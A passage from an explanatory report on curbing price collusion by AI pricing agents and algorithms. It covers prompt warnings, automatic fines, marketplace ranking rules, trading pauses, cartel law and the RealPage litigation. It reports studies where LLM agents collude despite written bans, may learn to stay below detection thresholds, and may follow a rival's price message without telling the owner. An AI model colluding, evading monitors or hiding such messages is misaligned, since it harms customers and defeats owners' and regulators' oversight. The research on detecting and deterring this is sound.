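The easiest remedy for high prices to apply is an extra sentence in the agent's instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested this in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with DeepSeek-V3.1 running both sellers. Fish and colleagues had two versions of the instructions, one about not undermining profitability and one with a reminder that a lower price sells more. Garra added a warning to both that the market was being monitored. The table compares this warning with two stronger remedies, a fine and a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. Each average covers seven runs.

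| Remedy | Price with the profitability wording | Price with the reminder about low prices | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Fine | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning would lower the two kiosks' price from about 4.85 to 4.36. Six of the seven pairs with the profitability wording still charged more than the competitive price. Agents with the reminder charged slightly more after the warning than before it, but there were so few runs that this could be chance.

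An outright ban did even less in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which simulated two firms that each decide how much of two products to make. The firms collude if each takes one product and leaves the other to its rival, giving both a small monopoly. A written ban on collusion and market division reduced severe collusion from 50% to 44% of runs, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it.

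Training can probably stop agents from making explicit agreements, since Claude Opus 5.5 refused to join any cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. But an agent can obey a ban on agreements and still keep its price high by watching its rival.

Owners could also word their agents' instructions more competitively. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes a small test in a similar two-product market, with Google's Gemini running both firms. The firms had split the products between them after two rounds when the instructions mentioned efficiency, but took five rounds to reach a partial split when each was told to dominate the market and outperform its rival. Such instructions may make agents compete too hard, as the kiosks' agents would if each aimed only to beat the other.

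An owner could also have the agent consider profit over a shorter period. This brought DeepSeek agents' prices down to the competitive level, but an agent that considers only today's profit has little reason to maintain quality.

A single owner may gain from using more competitive instructions, as in the GPT-4 test, but if both owners use them, both earn less than they would at the high price. Owners who notice this may prefer a supplier that leaves those instructions out, so voluntary changes to instructions are unlikely to be enough.

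### Showing customers the cheapest seller

An online marketplace decides which sellers a customer sees. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) tested two rules for making that choice on pairs of Q-learning sellers. Under the simpler rule, customers see only the cheapest seller.

| Products | Change in price | Change in customers' total gain |
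|---|---|---|
| Fairly different | −7% | −7% |
| Close substitutes | −8% | +35% |

Customers pay less but lose the choice of the other product, and this loss outweighs the saving when the products are fairly different. The result also depends on how the sellers learn. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 70% of customers seeing only the cheapest seller. Customers gained in 83% of the combinations when the products were close substitutes, but in only 13% when they were fairly different.

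Patient sellers can exploit the simple rule by all charging the same high price and taking turns being the one that customers see. The second rule deals with this by rewarding a price cut for longer. A seller that wins the top place keeps it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

To see why this breaks a cartel, suppose two online shops sell the same item to 100 customers a day. The item costs each shop 1, and customers will pay up to 3. If both shops charge 3, each earns 100 a day. Under the simple rule, a shop that cuts its price to 2.99 earns 199 for one day, then nothing after its rival drops to 1. Suppose instead that the marketplace applies the second rule with a margin of 1.20. The shop that undercuts can lower its price to 2.20 the next day and keep it there, because its rival would have to charge less than 1 to take the top place and would lose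 money on every sale. The first shop then earns 120 a day, which is more than the 100 from colluding, so undercutting is more profitable however much the shop values future profit. Its rival has the same incentive, so neither can count on the other to keep charging 3.

In theory, the second rule brings prices down to cost if the margin is large enough. In the simulations, it sometimes raised customers' gains by more than 75%. Johnson and colleagues (2023) explain in the published version of the paper that the rule stops the algorithms from taking turns and splitting the profit.

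But the rule protects whoever holds the top place. Suppose competition has brought the price down to 1, and a newcomer can supply the item for 0.50. To undercut that price by more than 1.20, the newcomer would have to pay customers to take the item. The rule also penalizes a shop that raises its price only because its wholesaler did. A marketplace would need some exceptions, which sellers' agents would try to exploit.

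*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) reports that rules designed by a learning program outperformed the hand-made ones from 2020. The program could learn almost as well without seeing the sellers' private information.

Several ordinary marketplace features can instead harm customers. Carnegie Mellon University describes a simulation in which ranking products by each customer's tastes raised prices, because cutting a product's price then did less to improve its ranking. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that showing customers more products can harm them when sellers use pricing algorithms. In simulations by Hickok (2024), customers' gains fell by 31% when the marketplace used its knowledge of demand to recommend prices to sellers.

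*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* points out that a marketplace taking a commission on sales has a direct reason to keep prices up. For the kiosks that reason would be weak, because a 10% commission would bring in 4.80 a day at a price of 4 and 4.95 at 5.5. With a fixed fee per drink, the marketplace would earn more at the lower price, where the kiosks sell 12 drinks a day instead of nine. How a marketplace charges its sellers is therefore a good clue to which rules it will adopt voluntarily.

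### Fines that start automatically

Garra's fine worked better than the warning, although the agents were never told about it. The only effect visible to them was that high prices earned less than expected. A program set a probability of detection by comparing the average price with the competitive and monopoly prices, and kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged. It multiplied the probability by this total and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. Among the pairs with the profitability wording, the fine took less than 5% of profit by the end, and prices were within 3% of the competitive level.

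The design follows a model by Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine doesn't. If a kiosk would pay the same fine at a price of 4.5 as at 5.5, it may as well charge 5.5.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made their fines public. A program checked for signs of collusion, such as a firm dominating one product or two firms changing their output together. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of that round's profit, and as a last step could suspend it from the market. Each firm received a notice of its status every round. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with improvement in all six combinations of models.

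The program imposed 427 fines over 90 runs, and total profit fell by 16%, partly because of the fines. About a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for a fine to deter a firm that cares only about profit, its size multiplied by the chance of being fined has to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. Each kiosk gains 2.25 a day by charging 5.5 instead of 4. If a marketplace has a 1% chance of catching a kiosk on any given day, the fine has to be at least 225, or more than 12 days' profit.

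The designers of both programs knew the sellers' costs and the demand for their products, information that a real marketplace lacks. A program that has to estimate a shop's costs may treat a rise in the wholesale price as collusion and fine honest shops. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that firms could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

Adding a third seller requires no such knowledge, and it brought prices down the most in Garra's test. The newcomer picked prices around the old competitive price rather than undercutting, but it took customers from the other two and pushed their prices below the new competitive level. Prices that low could ruin shops with high rents. A government can encourage real newcomers by making permits cheaper and faster to get, which has merits whether or not anyone is colluding.

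### Guaranteed trades and pauses

A marketplace can prevent some cheating of suppliers and customers by agents. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated 18 DeepSeek agents that each made one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could take a partner's goods and give nothing in return. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added up to 16 saboteurs that always cheated and measured how well the honest agents did.

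| Mechanism | Honest agents' total gain |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator completes the trade | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners who cheat | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Agents pay to punish cheats | 685 |

The mediator was free to use, and if both sides handed it a trade, neither could cheat. Contracts did badly because they took several steps and agents often refused to sign, so the number of trades fell by more than three quarters. Each result comes from a single run, so the order of the middle rows means little. The mediator's lead is more convincing because the mediator stayed effective against saboteurs that ran on a language model. The most damaging of six attack strategies cut honest agents' gains by 13%.

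A mediator for AI-run shops could hold a customer's payment until the goods arrive, and could issue refunds automatically. It couldn't stop an agent from inventing a rival quote. Many price agreements in the Arena collapsed because nobody could enforce them, so a mediator that enforced any deal two agents brought to it could help cartels. A marketplace should therefore limit the mediator to exchanges of goods and money.

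Trading pauses are a remedy for runaway prices. US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and they pause trading in individual shares whose prices move too far within minutes. A pause gives people time to find out whether a price reflects news or a fault. In May 2010, the E-mini began to recover soon after a pause.

A marketplace could similarly hold any price cut of more than half until a person confirms it. That would have caught the board game that went from £12.99 to a penny in 2014. To catch slow spirals, the limit needs to measure price changes over a longer period. The price of the book about flies rose by only 27% a day, so a daily limit of 50% would have allowed it, but a rule against doubling a price within a month would have stopped the rise on the third day.

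Trading pauses can make a panic worse if traders rush to sell before they begin. China introduced a market-wide pause in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after the pause had closed the market early on two days. Shops have less reason to rush, but a florist with wilting roses may need to cut prices deeply at once. Delaying price cuts would also give rivals time to match them, which would make undercutting less profitable.

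### Why cartel law asks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. Neither provision forbids a high price in itself or a decision that takes rivals' prices into account.

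The classic reason, which the legal scholar Donald Turner gave in 1962, is that a court could not tell the firms what to do differently. Suppose a court finds that two kiosks hold their price at 5.5 by watching each other. It can't order them to ignore each other's prices, because competing kiosks also respond to each other. To order them to charge 4, the court would have to work out costs and demand, then do it again whenever they changed.

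AI agents weaken this argument somewhat. A court can't rerun a shopkeeper's decisions, but an expert can put an agent in a simulated market and see how it responds to a price cut. Johnson and colleagues note that Harrington has asked whether the law should define collusion as high prices that rest on rewards and punishments. A court could then order a supplier to stop selling an agent that punishes price cuts. This test would miss the Q-learning pairs whose prices stayed high because they stopped experimenting too early, and the agents that misjudged their customers.

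Under current law, much depends on what passes between the agents.

| What the agents do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Agree on a price by email | Illegal, as it would be between people |
| One proposes a price and the other silently adopts it | Possibly a concerted practice in the EU and UK, harder to prove in the US |
| Both follow software that uses rivals' confidential data | Open to challenge in all three |
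| React only to each other's posted prices | Usually legal |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says in *AI and collusion* (March 2026) that it may also be able to fix coordination through a market investigation, without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. Such an investigation can lead to new rules for a market, but not to fines for past conduct. It can also take 18 months or more, and by then the shops may be running on different models.

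### Software as a go-between

Firms that never speak to each other can still coordinate through a shared supplier, which lawyers call hub-and-spoke collusion. If ten landlords each give the same adviser their private rent and occupancy data, and the adviser tells each of them what to charge, a court may treat the arrangement as a cartel with the adviser at its centre.

The US government's case against RealPage rested on this idea. The settlement of November 2025 bars RealPage's software from using competitors' confidential data to set rents, and lets the company train its models on such data only once the data are at least a year old. RealPage also had to change features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement restricts the use of confidential data, so it wouldn't stop software that reached high rents using public prices alone.

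Landlords who used the software have paid as well. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved the renters' settlements, which concern landlords' use of the software, according to Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the higher rents at $105 million a month nationwide. At that rate, the nearly $360 million covers about three and a half months.

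A group of states is still suing RealPage and rejects the company's argument that the federal settlement ends their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

US appeals courts have ruled differently on claims over hotel software from one supplier, Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels. The guests who sued in that case did not argue that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit let a similar claim against Atlantic City casino hotels proceed, finding it plausible but not deciding whether the hotels broke the law. 何 (2026), in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, reports that the guests in the Atlantic City case accuse the hotels of feeding private room rates and occupancy into the software and following its recommendations about 90% of the time.

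The difference matters for shops that rent the same agent. If the supplier uses one kiosk's private sales figures to set the other's price, the arrangement resembles the one in Atlantic City. If each copy of the agent uses only its own shop's records and the prices on display, the arrangement is more like the one in Las Vegas, even if both kiosks end up charging 5.5.

Two states have gone further than federal law. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not. It forbids using such a method as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into adopting its prices. It also lets people sue without first presenting facts that rule out independent decisions. The law applies to every industry, so it could cover a corner shop's repricer, but two shops that merely choose the same software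 and follow it freely may still be within the law.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to housing. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several owners' rents. The law removes the need to prove a conspiracy in the usual sense, but it may also ban software that helps landlords cut rents sooner in a recession. RealPage has sued to overturn the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

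In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, written for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue that the patchwork of vague laws leaves software companies and their customers unsure what is legal. They have a point about small firms, since an online shop may sell to customers in all fifty states and have no lawyer on staff.

### Who pays when nobody asked for a cartel?

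An owner who told an agent only to make money may still be liable for what it agrees with a rival. EU law generally holds employers liable when their employees collude with competitors. A firm is less readily liable for an outside contractor. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's highest court held that a firm is liable if it directed the contractor, knew of the plan and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. If an AI agent is a tool, its emails count as the owner's own, but courts have yet to settle whether a rented agent is more like a tool, a contractor or an employee.

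A business can also get into legal trouble by not responding to a message about prices. In the *Eturas* case, also from 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. An AI agent may follow such a message without telling its owner, so owners need software that alerts a person to any message about prices from a rival or supplier.

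Suppliers also face some risk, because the CMA says a company can be held to account if it gives rivals price recommendations based on confidential information from each of them. The supplier is also best able to prevent the problem, because it can test the agent before anyone rents it.

The CMA advises some businesses to audit the data and methods behind their prices, to test differently worded prompts, and to consider instructions that forbid collusion. The experiments suggest that testing is more useful than such instructions, since written bans had little effect. Jain and Kiran would require firms to disclose their pricing prompts. But a prompt can look harmless and still lead to high prices, and publishing it would help rivals predict the agent's behavior.

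A very small business can't easily do any of this alone. An audit that cost 1,000 a year would take about 15% of a kiosk's competitive profit, and the owner has no access to the model or to the rival's agent. The extra cost could also reduce the number of kiosks the market can support, which tends to raise prices. Testing is much cheaper for a supplier. Garra's experiments covered 84 simulated markets and cost about $100 in total model fees. A supplier could run tests like these for each new version and spread the cost across thousands of shops. Owners would then only need to keep the agent's instructions, messages and price records, which the software can store automatically.

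Fines may not deter small cartels. The maximum UK fine is 10% of annual turnover, or about 900 for a kiosk that charges 5.5. The kiosk gains about 820 from charging that price for a year, so even one year of collusion is worth the risk of a fine unless the chance of detection is above 91%. Individuals can also be disqualified as company directors or convicted of a crime, which may worry an owner more.

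Damages deter better because they grow with the overcharge. Each kiosk overcharges its customers by a total of 6.75 a day. US law allows cartel victims to claim three times their loss, or 20.25 a day, so collusion would be unprofitable if the chance of having to pay were above 11%. But suing the kiosks on one corner would hardly pay for a lawyer, because their overcharges come to only about 4,900 a year, spread over many customers. A case against a supplier with thousands of shops is more realistic.

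The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, to make detection more likely. Firms that confess can receive reduced penalties, and the CMA has extended this leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. An owner who finds a price agreement in an agent's emails therefore has a good reason to report it before the rival's owner does.

### Remedies that work against each other

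Public prices help customers find the cheapest shop, but they also let sellers see a price cut at once and match it. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete producers actually charged, hoping to strengthen competition. Within a year, prices had risen by 15% to 20%, probably because the producers could now see each other's previously secret discounts.

Prices that a shop posts for customers are also visible to rivals. A shopping agent could ask each shop for a private quote instead, but rivals' agents might pose as customers, and private quotes would let a shop charge more to people who seem willing to pay it. It would be simpler to keep each shop's sales, stock and costs confidential from its rivals, since customers don't need that information to compare offers.

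Using a mix of models does little to prevent high prices. In the *Institutional AI* simulations, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A mix may still help shops make different choices, as giving each shop its own random numbers does for some models. A faulty update to one model would also affect fewer shops.

Steering customers to the cheapest seller breaks cartels, but it can also put shops out of business. The five shops in *Agent Bazaar* needed a price of 1.33 to break even, so a ranking that pushed the price down to 1 would have ruined them all. *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* (Friedler, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that where sellers would otherwise undercut each other without end, a marketplace can produce a stable price by giving one carefully chosen seller a more prominent position. A marketplace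 therefore has to know whether its sellers are colluding or ruining each other before it chooses a ranking.

Price floors have the same problem. An owner can reasonably base a floor on the shop's own costs, but the legal risk grows when the floor comes from somewhere else. If one supplier gave all five shops a floor of 1.94, the shops would be as steady as the Sonnet shops, and their customers would pay about 46% more than the shops need to survive. An authority can tell the two kinds of floor apart by asking each owner for the rent and wholesale bills behind the number.
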